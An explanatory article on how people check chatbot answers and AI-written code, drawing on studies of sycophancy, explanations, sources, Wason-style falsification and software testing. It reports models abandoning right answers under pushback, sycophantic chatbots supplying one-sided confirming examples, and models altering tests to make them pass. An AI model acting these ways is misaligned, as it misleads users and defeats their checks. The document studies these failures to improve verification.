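A user who always asked "Are you sure?" and took the second answer would end up with 174 right answers instead of 169 with Gemini 3 Pro, but 67 instead of 133 with GPT-5.2. A user who doesn't know how their model reacts to doubt can't tell what a changed answer means. The wording of the challenge also matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its right answers when asked whether it was sure, but gave up 71% of them when told it was wrong.

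One respondent to the survey in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) found it "a bit suspicious" when a chatbot apologised and came round to their view without proper reasoning.

A user who knows some history might suggest an answer by asking, "Wasn't it Luna 9?" When Tran's follow-up message named the right answer, Qwen2.5-7B corrected 57 of its 81 wrong answers (70%). When the message named a plausible wrong answer, the model gave up 77 of its 119 right answers (65%). It gave way to bad suggestions almost as often as to good ones, so its agreement was little evidence that a suggestion was right.

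Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found a similar effect in other small open models. The models were 14 to 49 percentage points more likely to end up with a particular answer if the user's objection named it than if the objection only said they were wrong. Someone who wants to know about Luna 9 would do better to ask which spacecraft had landed softly before June 1966, because that question doesn't reveal the answer the user expects.

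One of Tran's messages did separate right answers from wrong ones. It told the model to reply "abstain" if it wasn't confident. Tran tried this on the 81 wrong answers and the 114 right ones that had survived re-asking. The model abstained on 94% of the wrong ones and 62% of the right ones. That left about 5 wrong answers and 43 right ones, so an answer the model still gave was right about 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 6, better than that of the discriminating check in the earlier invented example. But the user also loses most of the right answers and has to look them up elsewhere. The result also comes from one small model and one set of trivia questions.

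### Asking for reasons and sources

People can also ask a chatbot to justify its answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each. Participants couldn't search the web, but they could open any sources ChatGPT gave them. They then went through the same questions again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as "Explain step by step" and "Explain why your answer may be wrong".

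The follow-up prompts made no meaningful difference to accuracy. People gave the same final answer in 44 of the 47 cases they completed twice. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Some said they became more confident because ChatGPT gave the same answer several times, but Tran's results suggest that this is a poor reason.

However, there was little to correct, because people had given only 11 wrong answers in the first round. In the second round, they corrected three of these and didn't change any right answers to wrong ones. Kim and colleagues ran the study to find out what influences people. They warn that it is too small for statistical conclusions.

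It does show how questioning can succeed. One person asked whether Tesla had introduced its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The person noticed the inconsistency, checked the facts one at a time over three more rounds, and reached the right answer. Another accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw from the sources that ChatGPT had the wrong board size. Over both rounds, people reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT started with a wrong one, and in seven of these cases they had checked sources.

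Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment to separate the effects of explanations and sources. They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions, with answers from a made-up AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both, or neither.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
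| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. They were poor evidence because ChatGPT could write them for either kind of answer. For each question, the researchers asked it why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a fluent paragraph both times. If a model can write reasons for any answer, asking it for reasons is a check that wrong answers will almost always pass.

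The content of an explanation was more useful than the fact that the AI gave one. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the 12 for right answers did. In one, the AI wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83% of those whose explanations were consistent. So a contradiction was a good sign of an error, but most people either missed it or accepted the answer anyway.

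Sources reduced overreliance, though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. The links were real and mostly accurate. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who were offered sources but opened none. Most people who opened a source still accepted the wrong answer. Those who opened sources chose to, so they may have been more careful in other ways.

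Answers that look complete also discourage people from asking more. After a right answer with no explanation or sources, 71% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask. This fell to 28% when the answer came with an explanation, and to 13% when it came with an explanation and sources. For wrong answers, the figures were 65%, 28% and 26%.

The best way to present answers depends on how often the AI is right. Theta was right only half the time, which made sources without an explanation the best option. If it had been right 91% of the time, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would have scored 70% with sources only and 75% with both sources and an explanation. They would have scored 91% by accepting every answer.

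### When the chatbot chooses the evidence

A user can also ask a chatbot for examples. This feels more like gathering evidence than asking "Are you sure?", but the chatbot chooses the examples. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths treat sycophancy as biased sampling. Even if every example is true and the user reasons perfectly about each one, the user can still become certain of something false.

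Their argument uses Bayes' rule, which says how much an example *d* should change someone's belief in a hypothesis *h*:

p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here p(h) is how strongly the person believes the hypothesis before seeing the example, p(d | h) is how probable the example is if the hypothesis is true, and p(d) is how probable the example is overall, given everything the person thinks might be true.

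In an invented example, a user thinks there is a 60% chance that films are getting longer and a 40% chance that they are getting shorter. Films are in fact getting shorter. The user asks a chatbot to name a film series and compares the length of its latest film with that of its first. The latest film is longer in 80% of series if films are getting longer, but in only 20% if they are getting shorter.

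1. **An unbiased chatbot** picks a series at random and ignores what the user thinks. There is an 80% chance that the latest film is shorter, which lowers the user's belief that films are getting longer from 60% to 27%. There is a 20% chance that it's longer, which raises the belief to 86%. On average the belief falls to 39%. After ten examples, typically eight shorter and two longer, it is below 0.1%.
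2. **A sycophantic chatbot** picks an example as if whatever the user says were true. Suppose 100 users like this one each name a hypothesis, with 60 saying "longer" and 40 saying "shorter". Of the first group, 48 get a series whose latest film is longer. So do eight of the second group. These 56 people are now 86% sure that films are getting longer, and the other 44 are 27% sure. The average is still 60%, so the group has learned nothing.
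3. **A single user** who keeps saying "longer" will typically get eight series with a longer latest film for every two with a shorter one. After ten examples, they are more than 99.9% sure of something false.

The average belief in a hypothesis always stays the same in the second step. Users name each hypothesis in proportion to how much they believe it, so the chatbot gives a particular example d with probability p(d). Bayes' rule divides by p(d), so the two cancel when we average over examples, and the average belief after the example equals the belief before it, p(h).

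The users in this argument have no confirmation bias. Their only mistake is to think the chatbot drew its examples from the world, when it drew them from what they had said. A user who understood this would give the examples no weight, because the chatbot would have offered supporting examples whether or not the hypothesis was true.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of Wason's 2-4-6 game. The hidden rule was that all three numbers must be even. Each person saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. A chatbot based on GPT-5.1 then showed them another triple that fitted the rule, and they guessed and rated again. After one more triple they gave their final guess. Each person used one of five versions of the chatbot, each with different instructions.

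| Chatbot | How it chose the triples | Found the rule | Change in confidence, first to last guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Disconfirming | To fit the rule but contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Agreeable | No instructions on triples, but told to praise the person's thinking | 11.8% | Shown only in a chart |
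| Confirming | To fit both the rule and the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default | No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the default chatbot became more confident, and very few found the rule. They did about as badly as people whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. Batista and Griffiths report that the two groups were statistically equivalent in how often they found the rule, but they counted any difference of less than about 12 percentage points as equivalent, a generous margin when the rates are 6% and 8%.

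The random examples worked best, far better than examples designed to contradict the person's guess, probably because each one ruled out more possible rules. Someone who guesses "going up by two" might get 2-8-14 from the disconfirming chatbot. That refutes the guess, but the numbers still go up by equal steps, so the rule could be "going up by the same amount." A random triple such as 38-4-52 would eliminate both rules, along with every other rule about increasing numbers. People had only two new triples to learn from, so eliminating one guess at a time was too slow.

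Random examples aren't always the best evidence, though. The ones people saw here all fitted the rule, so they could show people that their guess was too narrow but not that it was too broad. Someone who guessed "any three numbers" would have seen nothing to contradict it.

The results support falsification less than they support unbiased evidence. More people found the rule with the disconfirming chatbot (14.1%) than with the confirming one (8.4%), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The disconfirming chatbot beat the default one only narrowly, on a one-sided test. Its clearest effect was on confidence, which didn't follow accuracy. People who failed to find the rule with the disconfirming chatbot lost 15.8 points of confidence on average, while the whole group lost 20.6, so the few who found it must have lost roughly 50. They may have felt surer of an obvious first guess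 than of a better one reached after a surprise.

More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. If those who left were stuck, the random group's 29.5% success rate is too high. But even if 16% of the group had also left before giving a final rule, and all of them would have failed, the rate would still have been about 25%.

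The experiment shows how different kinds of evidence affect people, but not how people question a chatbot when they are free to choose, because the participants never proposed a triple. It also doesn't explain why the default chatbot gave unhelpful triples. Batista and Griffiths suggest that training may have taught it to agree with users, or that it may have treated a stated guess as a request for examples of that guess. People were no less likely to find the rule with a chatbot instructed to praise them than with the default one, so flattery and one-sided evidence may be separate problems.

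### Can a model do the falsifying?

If chatbots tend to offer supporting evidence, users could perhaps ask them to look for errors instead. This requires a model that is good at choosing tests its own answer might fail.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, gave models a harder version of Wason's game. Each game started with a triple that fitted several plausible rules. The numbers in 79-43-31, for example, are all prime, but they are also all positive and never increase. The model guessed a rule, proposed a triple, learned whether the triple fitted the real rule and guessed again, for up to 45 rounds. The researchers tested eleven set-ups, including three models tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and counted how many negative tests each ran for every positive one.

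All the models ran more positive tests than negative ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most successful, ran about two negative tests for every three positive ones and found the rule in 73% of games. The worst, Qwen3-8B without reasoning, found it in 6%. Models that ran more negative tests generally found the rule more often.

Jhaveri and colleagues call a preference for positive tests confirmation bias, though they acknowledge Klayman and Ha's point that the two aren't the same. They chose mostly broad rules, as Wason did, so negative tests were most likely to expose a wrong guess. But the balance of tests isn't the only thing that affects success. When the researchers switched reasoning on in Qwen3-32B, it found the rule in 41% of games instead of 33%, even though it ran only about one negative test for every seven positive ones, down from one for every two.

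The researchers then tried two kinds of instruction that had helped people:

- **Think in opposites.** The model picks a property of the last triple and proposes one that is opposite in that respect. If the last triple was increasing, for example, it might try a decreasing one.
- **Two goals.** The model looks for two rules at once, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples, as in the experiment by Tweney and colleagues.

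On average, thinking in opposites and looking for two rules raised the success rate from 42% to 56%, but only for the six set-ups with reasoning. For the five without it, thinking in opposites raised the average from 19% to 25%, but looking for two rules lowered it to 13%. Thinking in opposites also helped outside number games, raising Qwen3-32B's success with reasoning from 57% to 86% in a task where models had to work out which objects switched on a machine.

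Training can also build in the habit of thinking in opposites. Jhaveri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the tests it had proposed when told to think this way. It then did better at both games without the instruction, and became better at correcting itself in maths. With up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, it solved 60% of the problems from a difficult 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 33% for the untrained version. A larger model improved by less, and that gain could have been due to chance.

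In the maths test, however, the researchers told the model each time that its answer was wrong, which someone checking a chatbot's answer can't do. In the number game, the model chose the tests but also got the results from outside. Tran cites work by Huang and colleagues in which models rarely improved their reasoning when they tried to correct themselves without outside feedback.

So a model might help falsify an answer if it proposes the checks and the results come from somewhere else. If asked how to test the claim that Surveyor 1 was first, it could suggest looking for earlier landings, and the user or a search tool could look. GPT-4 gave this kind of help in Recchia and colleagues' experiment by suggesting research questions, though most of the questions for its wrong answers weren't much use. In another of their studies, people did get a model to contradict itself by questioning it.

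Outside evidence can lead a model to correct mistakes that it repeats when re-asked. Tran took wrong answers that several models had kept when re-asked and showed the models a sentence from a relevant document. If the sentence contained the right answer, the models corrected between 67% and 76% of their mistakes. If it didn't, they corrected at most 12%, and irrelevant or incomplete sentences also led them to abandon many right answers. The usefulness of pasting a web page into the chat and asking "Does this change your answer?" therefore depends on the page, and someone who already has a page that settles the question doesn't need to ask the model about it.

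Users can also ask a second model. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about legal advice from AI, found users who compare the answers of ChatGPT and Gemini. One described making the models "argue with each other" to find mistakes and omissions. Models tend to follow an answer that the user names, so it's probably better to ask the second model the original question without including the first model's answer.

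If the two models disagree, at least one is wrong, and the user knows to look further. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models learn from much of the same text and can pick up the same mistakes. For example, both could have learned the mistake about elephants and mirrors from the web.

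## Testing code written by AI

A program is easier to check than most AI answers because the user can run it and see what it does. Programmers do this with tests, which pair an input with the result the program should give. They usually write tests as code so that they can run them again. Written tests also help anyone studying how people check answers, because they show which case a person looked at and what result that person expected, while a web search leaves behind a query and some page addresses.

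Software researchers call a test positive if it uses an input that the program should process normally, such as a valid date in a booking form, and negative if it uses an input that the program should refuse, such as 31 February. Some also count a test as negative if it covers a situation that the specification (the description of what the program should do) doesn't mention. These terms roughly match Klayman and Ha's if the hypothesis is that the program should process a given input normally.

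### One wrong symbol

Suppose Ruth wants a function that works out delivery charges for a shop. Orders of £50 or more ship free, and smaller orders cost £5 to deliver. A chatbot writes this:

```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
    return 5
```

The symbol `>` means "more than", so the function charges £5 for an order of exactly £50. The chatbot should have written `>=`, which means "at least". Ruth tries the first three orders in the table, and Owen tries the fourth.

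| Order | Correct charge | What the function returns | Test passes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £20 | £5 | 5 | Yes |
| £80 | £0 | 0 | Yes |
| £120 | £0 | 0 | Yes |
| £50 | £0 | 5 | No |

All four are positive tests, because the shop should accept all four orders. Ruth's orders of £20 and £80 would expose a function that had the two charges the wrong way round. But her tests would pass with either symbol, so their likelihood ratio for this error is 1. Owen asked where a wrong function would be most likely to go wrong, and chose the point where the charge changes. If he had picked whole-pound orders between £1 and £100 at random, each test would have had a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error.

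Ruth's first two tests also run every line of the function, which programmers call 100% coverage.

A negative test would be an order of −£10. The function returns 5, when it should probably reject the order. This is a second fault, and Ruth learns nothing about the first by finding it. Writing more negative tests is therefore not the same as testing where the program is likely to fail.

### Positive test bias

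Software testers, much like Wason's students, favour tests meant to show that a program works, a tendency called positive test bias. Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues reviewed their own experiments in *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals* (1993) and reported that testers ran about four times as many of these tests as tests that challenged the program. Skilled computer scientists who had no specification made one up, but still mostly tested that the program did what it should.

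Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues (1994), in *Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective*, ran two experiments in which people with varying expertise tested what a piece of software did. Participants tended to test only the functions that the specification described. More expertise and a fuller specification reduced this bias but didn't remove it, and only one experiment showed that the fuller specification helped. The "experts" in this line of research were mostly advanced computer science students.

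Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the same two things and whether the program contained errors. They found the bias in every condition, and in some cases it was stronger when the program had errors. They then asked testers to think aloud, and found that the testers took their ideas about what to test from the specification.

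That suggests why a fuller specification helps. If it covers what should happen when someone enters 31 February, a tester who only confirms each item in it will still run that negative test.

In *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark had 14 master's students write a program that scores a bowling game, along with tests for it. They then ran each student's tests on all the other students' programs. The students wrote about two positive tests for every negative one, but the negative tests found more errors.

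| | Positive tests | Negative tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests written | 146 | 71 |
| Errors found | 226 | 348 |
| Errors per test | 1.5 | 4.9 |

These figures probably make negative tests look more effective than they were. A test that failed on five programs counted as five errors. The researchers also defined a negative test as one that went beyond the written requirements, so some of the "errors" may have been another student's reasonable choices about things the requirements left open.

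A later experiment with volunteers at the Indian software company Infosys gave a similar result (Čaušević, Shukla and colleagues, 2013, *Effects of Negative Testing on TDD*). Negative tests made up 29% of the tests but revealed 71% of the defects, about six times as many per test as positive ones.

In more recent experiments, researchers have counted the tests that follow the specification and those that go beyond it. *Confirmation bias and time pressure* (Salman, Turhan and colleagues, 2023) combined an experiment in Oulu, Finland, with three replications. Testers again designed relatively more tests that followed the specification. Time pressure increased the imbalance in the combined data, although the Oulu experiment hadn't shown this on its own.

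Salman and colleagues call the imbalance confirmation bias, but a count of tests can't show that testers wanted the program to pass. It's sensible to check first that a program does its main job, since that's what most users need. The count does show which errors the testers had a chance of finding.

### How people check AI-written code

Early studies of AI coding assistants found that people checked very unevenly. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. When programmers already knew what they wanted, they glanced at a suggestion to see whether it had the expected shape, then quickly accepted or rejected it. When they weren't sure how to proceed, they checked more thoroughly, for example by running the code.

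Barke and colleagues describe a scenario, inspired by what they observed, in which a programmer trusts Copilot's suggestions because the first three look alike. The similarity is weak reassurance, since all three come from the same model and could easily share a mistake.

Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested whether people check code better when they can see what it is doing. Seventeen people used an editor with an AI assistant, and for eight of them the editor also continuously displayed the values inside the running program. One task needed code that found the most common pair of letters in a string, choosing the alphabetically first pair in a tie. All five of the AI's suggestions for this task were wrong.

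Three of the nine people without the display submitted faulty code that they thought was correct. One of them never ran it. The other two ran a single suggestion on the example that came with the task. That example contained a tie, so it was a discriminating check and the code failed it, but neither noticed. One had relied partly on a comment in the code describing ties as resolved alphabetically.

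These two people had an input but hadn't worked out the correct result for it, so a wrong answer looked fine. Nobody with the display made this mistake, but the groups were so small that the difference could easily be chance. The AI was also a 2022 model, far weaker than today's.

Surveys suggest that many people still check AI-written code by running it and seeing whether the result looks right. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts in which scientists, mostly at US universities, described a time in 2025 when they used AI to help with programming.

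| How they judged the AI's work | Share of accounts |
| --- | --- |
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot it produced | 16.2% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a written set of tests | 2.8% |

An account could mention several methods. The first row includes every account that mentioned running the code, even if the person reported only that it ran without errors or that they had "tested" it. Ruth's function runs without errors on every order, so running it without looking at the result would never expose the wrong symbol. Comparing the output with a known result is much better, but scientists often write code because they don't know the result yet. How sure people were of their own judgement was not reliably linked to the methods they reported, but it was linked to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

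These are self-reports, and someone who wrote "I tested it" may have tried a dozen awkward inputs. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) instead watched 14 student and professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each, and recorded 2,013 actions. They judged 48.8% of these actions to be biased, with a higher rate for actions that involved a language model. Two common categories among the actions involving a model were instant gratification (19.3%) and suggester preference (12.6%).

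Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 22 other developers, who reported that they often or always met 12 of the researchers' 15 categories of bias. Their answers show what developers recognise in a described scenario, but can't confirm how often these biases occur.

The observed rate of 48.8% is also hard to interpret. The categories combine 90 different biases, so many actions could fall under at least one, and the researchers had to infer what the developers were thinking. A biased action can also have a good result. Most importantly, the rate doesn't measure how people test code. A developer who pastes in a suggestion without reading it and one who runs five positive tests on it might both count as biased.

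In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?*, Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues (2026) recorded the screens of 18 students as they wrote tests for two Java programs. Ten could use a general AI assistant, and eight used a tutor that pointed out untested behaviour but wouldn't write tests. Those with the general assistant produced more tests, while those with the tutor spent more of their time writing and verifying tests themselves. Most measures of test quality were similar for the two groups. The researchers supplied the programs, so this is evidence about testing with AI rather than testing AI-written code.

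None of these studies compares how many positive and negative tests people run on AI-written code. Judging by the older experiments, people probably run mostly positive ones, but a user who didn't write the code may be more willing to try to break it.

### When the AI writes the tests too

Ruth could ask the chatbot to test its own function. It might reread the rule and try an order of £50, expecting a charge of £0, which would expose the error. Or it might see that the code charges £5 for an order of £50 and write a test that expects £5. This test would pass, but it would fail if someone later corrected the function.

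*Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) recommends deciding on the expected results before the AI writes any code. It warns that models will often alter tests to make them pass without solving the problem. Writing tests first doesn't make them better at finding faults, though. In the bowling experiment, half of the students wrote their tests before their code, and their tests were no better than the other students'.

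AI-written tests have much the same gaps as human ones. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, had four models, including GPT-5.4, write tests for 895 complicated Java functions. About a fifth of the 14,320 results didn't run successfully. Among those that did, the tests tried both true and false in over 93% of the cases where that was relevant, but they often left out the inputs that programs tend to mishandle:

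- They tried an empty input, such as a list with nothing in it, in 38.8% of the relevant cases.
- They tried a missing value, which Java calls "null", in 34.8%.
- They tried a negative number in 23.8%.

The tests also rarely checked a function's error-handling code. Simple functions had the same gaps, though the gaps were smaller, so difficulty doesn't fully explain them.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a comparison on real bugs in Python programs, is more favourable to AI. The models' tests covered an average of 5.0 unusual cases, compared with 3.0 for human tests, and found more faults. But the human tests did better when the fault wasn't known beforehand, as when someone checks new code. The two studies can both be right, since a model can try more unusual cases than a person and still miss most of those that matter.

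Models do much better when asked to break a program. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, gave models a programming contest problem and one attempted solution. The model had to decide whether the solution was correct and, if not, produce an input on which it would fail. The researchers then ran the solution on that input and compared its output with a correct program's.

Without running any code, GPT-5.5 found inputs that broke 81.5% of the faulty programs, and Claude Opus 4.8 found inputs that broke 75.7%. Some of these programs had passed the contest's standard tests and failed only when a person found an input that broke them. GPT-5.5 broke 77% of those, and Claude Opus 4.8 broke 67%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

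The same models also rejected correct programs. On the harder problems in a set that mixed correct and faulty solutions, GPT-5.5 rejected about 20% of the correct ones and Claude Opus 4.8 about 32%. These errors matter most when the code is usually correct. Suppose 90 of 100 programs are correct, and a model rejects 20% of the correct ones and 96% of the faulty ones, as GPT-5.5 did on those problems. It will reject 18 correct programs and about 10 faulty ones, so nearly two-thirds of its rejections will be wrong.

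The user can check a reported bug by running the input that the model proposes. If the program handles that input incorrectly, the bug is real, however unreliable the model's verdict is. Finding no such input is weaker evidence that the program is correct, because the model may have missed one.

Deng and colleagues left out this requirement in a trial run when training a smaller model of their own. They rewarded the model only for the right verdict, and 85% of the programs it saw were faulty. It went from running tools about five times per program to less than once, and its verdicts on new programs were right less than 60% of the time. When they gave most of the reward for finding an input that broke the program, the model found such inputs for 63% of the faulty programs, up from 41% before training.

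The researchers had contest problems that specify exactly what a program should do, and a correct program to compare with, but Ruth has only the shop's rule. If a model generates a test order of £50, she can use the rule to work out the correct charge and see that the function is wrong. If it generates an order of −£10, the rule doesn't cover it, and she has to ask the shop.

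## Measuring a checker's strategy

Researchers have to infer a checker's strategy from searches, clicks and perhaps a few remarks, because a web search, unlike a software test, doesn't show what result the person expected. They can do this in at least four ways, which can lead to different conclusions about the same person.

### Scoring one log four ways

Suppose Nadia gets the same reply as Ruth, that Surveyor 1 made the first soft landing on the Moon, and thinks it is 70% likely to be right. She makes five checks in ten minutes, thinking aloud, and ends up 90% sure. (The log is invented.)

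| Check | What she types | What she says aloud | What she finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Surveyor 1 landing date | "I need the date to see if anything got there earlier." | 2 June 1966 |
| 2 | Surveyor 1 first soft landing | "Somebody may dispute this." | A NASA page that lists the landing as a first |
| 3 | Moon missions in order | "One earlier landing would sink it." | A list of American missions with no earlier soft landing |
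| 4 | Was Apollo 11 the first soft landing? | "That's the famous one, so I'd better rule it out." | No, Apollo 11 landed in 1969 |
| 5 | "Are you sure?" (to the chatbot) | "If it's wrong, it might back down." | "Yes" |

None of the checks exposed the error, but two might have. Check 2 could have led her to NASA's page on Luna 9, and in check 3 a list that included Soviet craft would have shown the earlier landing.

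**Type of test.** For each check, the researcher asks what Nadia should expect if the answer is right. The date should match, sources should call Surveyor 1 the first, and the chatbot should stand by its answer, so checks 1, 2 and 5 are positive tests. Checks 3 and 4 are negative tests, because she should find no earlier landing and Apollo 11 shouldn't be first. This method works well in Wason's game, where players write down their hypotheses. With a web search, whether a test counts as positive or negative can depend on the researcher's wording. If the question in check 3 is "Does Surveyor 1 come first on the list?", the expected answer is "yes" and the test becomes positive. Asking people to write down what they expect before each check would avoid this. Counting positive and negative tests also ignores how likely each test is to expose an error. Check 4 is a negative test, but it could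 have exposed an error only if the true answer had been Apollo 11.

**Direction of query.** *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024) gives a way to score searches. In its first experiment, 115 people looked up a controversial topic, such as cancelling student debt, with either a web search or a GPT-4 chatbot that drew on the same articles. Coders who didn't know which system a person had used sorted 391 queries into those that supported the person's existing view, those that opposed it, neutral ones, and messages that weren't queries. Each person's score was

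(supporting queries − opposing queries) / all queries.

The average was 1.5% for web search and about 15% for the chatbot. Nadia typed one supporting query (check 2) and one opposing query (check 4), so her search was balanced and her score is 0%.

People in that experiment typed only three or four queries each, so a single query could change a score by 25 points or more. The score also depends partly on the system. In a second experiment, people whose chatbot leaned towards their views scored 43%, compared with 16% for those with a neutral one. A query may also only repeat words already on the screen. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes this problem with AI agents that were given a hypothesis before they searched. The researchers couldn't tell from the queries whether an agent favoured the hypothesis or was only echoing its wording.

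Transcripts of what people say come closest to showing their purpose. A coding scheme in *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) separates three things students do in a chat: pointing out a suspected mistake, asking the AI to re-check its work, and asking follow-up questions meant to expose errors. Going by the words alone, Nadia's "Are you sure?" is a request to re-check, but her remark shows that she hoped to catch the chatbot in a mistake. A coder who uses her remarks would count all five checks as attempts to falsify the answer.

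Thinking aloud can change what people do. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried it in pilot tests for *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* and gave it up. People working alone stopped talking, and people under supervision found the task more demanding. When asked to label their actions afterwards, participants mostly repeated what they had done and didn't explain why.

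**Belief change.** Researchers can also compare how sure people are of the AI's answer before and after checking, separately for right and wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues did this with 192 people who questioned GPT-3.5 about law, medicine and Lojban. People's odds that the model's answer was correct typically grew by a factor of 4.5 when it was right and 2.2 when it was wrong. Nadia's odds for a wrong answer grew by a factor of nearly four, from 7:3 to 9:1. On this measure, she seems to have been looking for support for the answer.

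| Measure | Nadia's score | What it suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of test | 3 positive, 2 negative | Slightly more positive testing |
| Direction of query | 1 supporting, 1 opposing, 2 neutral | Balanced search |
| Transcript | 5 of 5 checks meant to find a mistake | Falsifying strategy |
| Belief change | 70% to 90% on a wrong answer | Confirming strategy |

Counting the checks and timing them wouldn't settle the disagreement. Five checks in ten minutes could all be searches for dates in the reply or all searches for earlier landings. Ruth learned less from four checks than Owen did from one.

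### Why a rise in confidence proves little

Nadia was trying to refute the answer, but a misleading page and an incomplete list made her surer of it. Even without misleading sources, a good check will sometimes raise confidence in a wrong answer. The discriminating check in the earlier invented example passes 20% of wrong answers. When one passes, the checker should go from 75% to 93% sure that it is right.

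Averages over many answers are more informative. After the discriminating check, a person who reads the results correctly should be, on average, 87% sure of right answers and 40% sure of wrong ones. After the weak check, they should be 78% and 66% sure. The gap between the two averages therefore measures how well the checks separated right answers from wrong ones, whatever the person was trying to do.

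If average confidence in wrong answers rises, the problem may be how people interpret evidence rather than how they search for it. In *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*, physicians who had received a suggested diagnosis did not request significantly more or less further information than other physicians, but they rated it as more supportive of their initial diagnosis, although it had very little diagnostic value. People may also defer to the AI. *What's the Difference?* acknowledges that deference alone could explain how often its participants changed their diagnoses, without any preference for confirming evidence.

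### Does strategy predict who catches the error?

Few studies have sorted people by how they searched and then counted who found the mistake. The most direct one is about psychiatrists, not AI. Mendel, Traut-Mattausch and colleagues (2011), in *Why psychiatrists stick to wrong preliminary diagnoses*, gave 75 psychiatrists and 75 medical students the case of a 65-year-old man who had taken too many sleeping pills. The man had Alzheimer's disease, but the researchers had written the case to look like depression, and 96% of participants chose depression as their preliminary diagnosis.

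Participants then saw 12 one-line summaries, six supporting each diagnosis, and could ask for the full text behind any of them. Mendel and colleagues called a search confirmatory if the person requested more texts for their preliminary diagnosis than against it, disconfirmatory if they requested fewer, and balanced if the numbers were equal.

| Search | Psychiatrists with a wrong final diagnosis | Students with a wrong final diagnosis |
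| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmatory | 7 of 10 (70%) | 12 of 19 (63%) |
| Balanced | 15 of 32 (47%) | 9 of 33 (27%) |
| Disconfirmatory | 9 of 33 (27%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |

After the researchers allowed for experience, age and the number of texts people read, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about seven times as high after a disconfirmatory search as after a confirmatory one. People who requested six texts or fewer also had lower odds, about 0.4 times those of people who requested more. But the number of texts doesn't show a person's strategy, because two people could each read six texts, one choosing all six for depression and the other all six for Alzheimer's.

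This is good evidence that people who search one-sidedly miss more errors, but it doesn't show how much changing their strategy would help. The full texts contained strong evidence for Alzheimer's and only weak evidence for depression, so anyone who looked for evidence against a first diagnosis of depression was bound to see the better evidence. Only six of the 150 participants started with the right diagnosis, too few to show whether looking for contrary evidence makes people abandon right answers. Mendel and colleagues warn that it could, and recommend a balanced search.

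*Patients’ Use of the Internet to Find Reliable Medical Information* (Kwakernaak, Eekhof and colleagues, 2019) found a similar pattern in ordinary web searches, but it disappeared on closer analysis. The researchers gave 155 Dutch adults one of four sets of symptoms and classified their search terms. Of those who searched for a suspected illness, such as "melanoma", 31% found the right diagnosis, compared with 33% of those who searched a general area, such as "skin conditions", and 50% of those who searched for the symptoms themselves. But most people who searched for a suspected illness had the hardest case, a harmless skin growth that many took for cancer. Once the researchers accounted for the case, age, education and the quality of the websites, strategy made no significant difference.

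No study seems to have classified people's checks of AI answers as confirming or falsifying and related them to the errors they caught. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of people using AI. All 18 examined whether people relied on what the AI told them, but only six examined whether they verified it. Blanchard and colleagues recommend recording attempts to verify separately from successful ones, because a person can check an answer and still miss the error.

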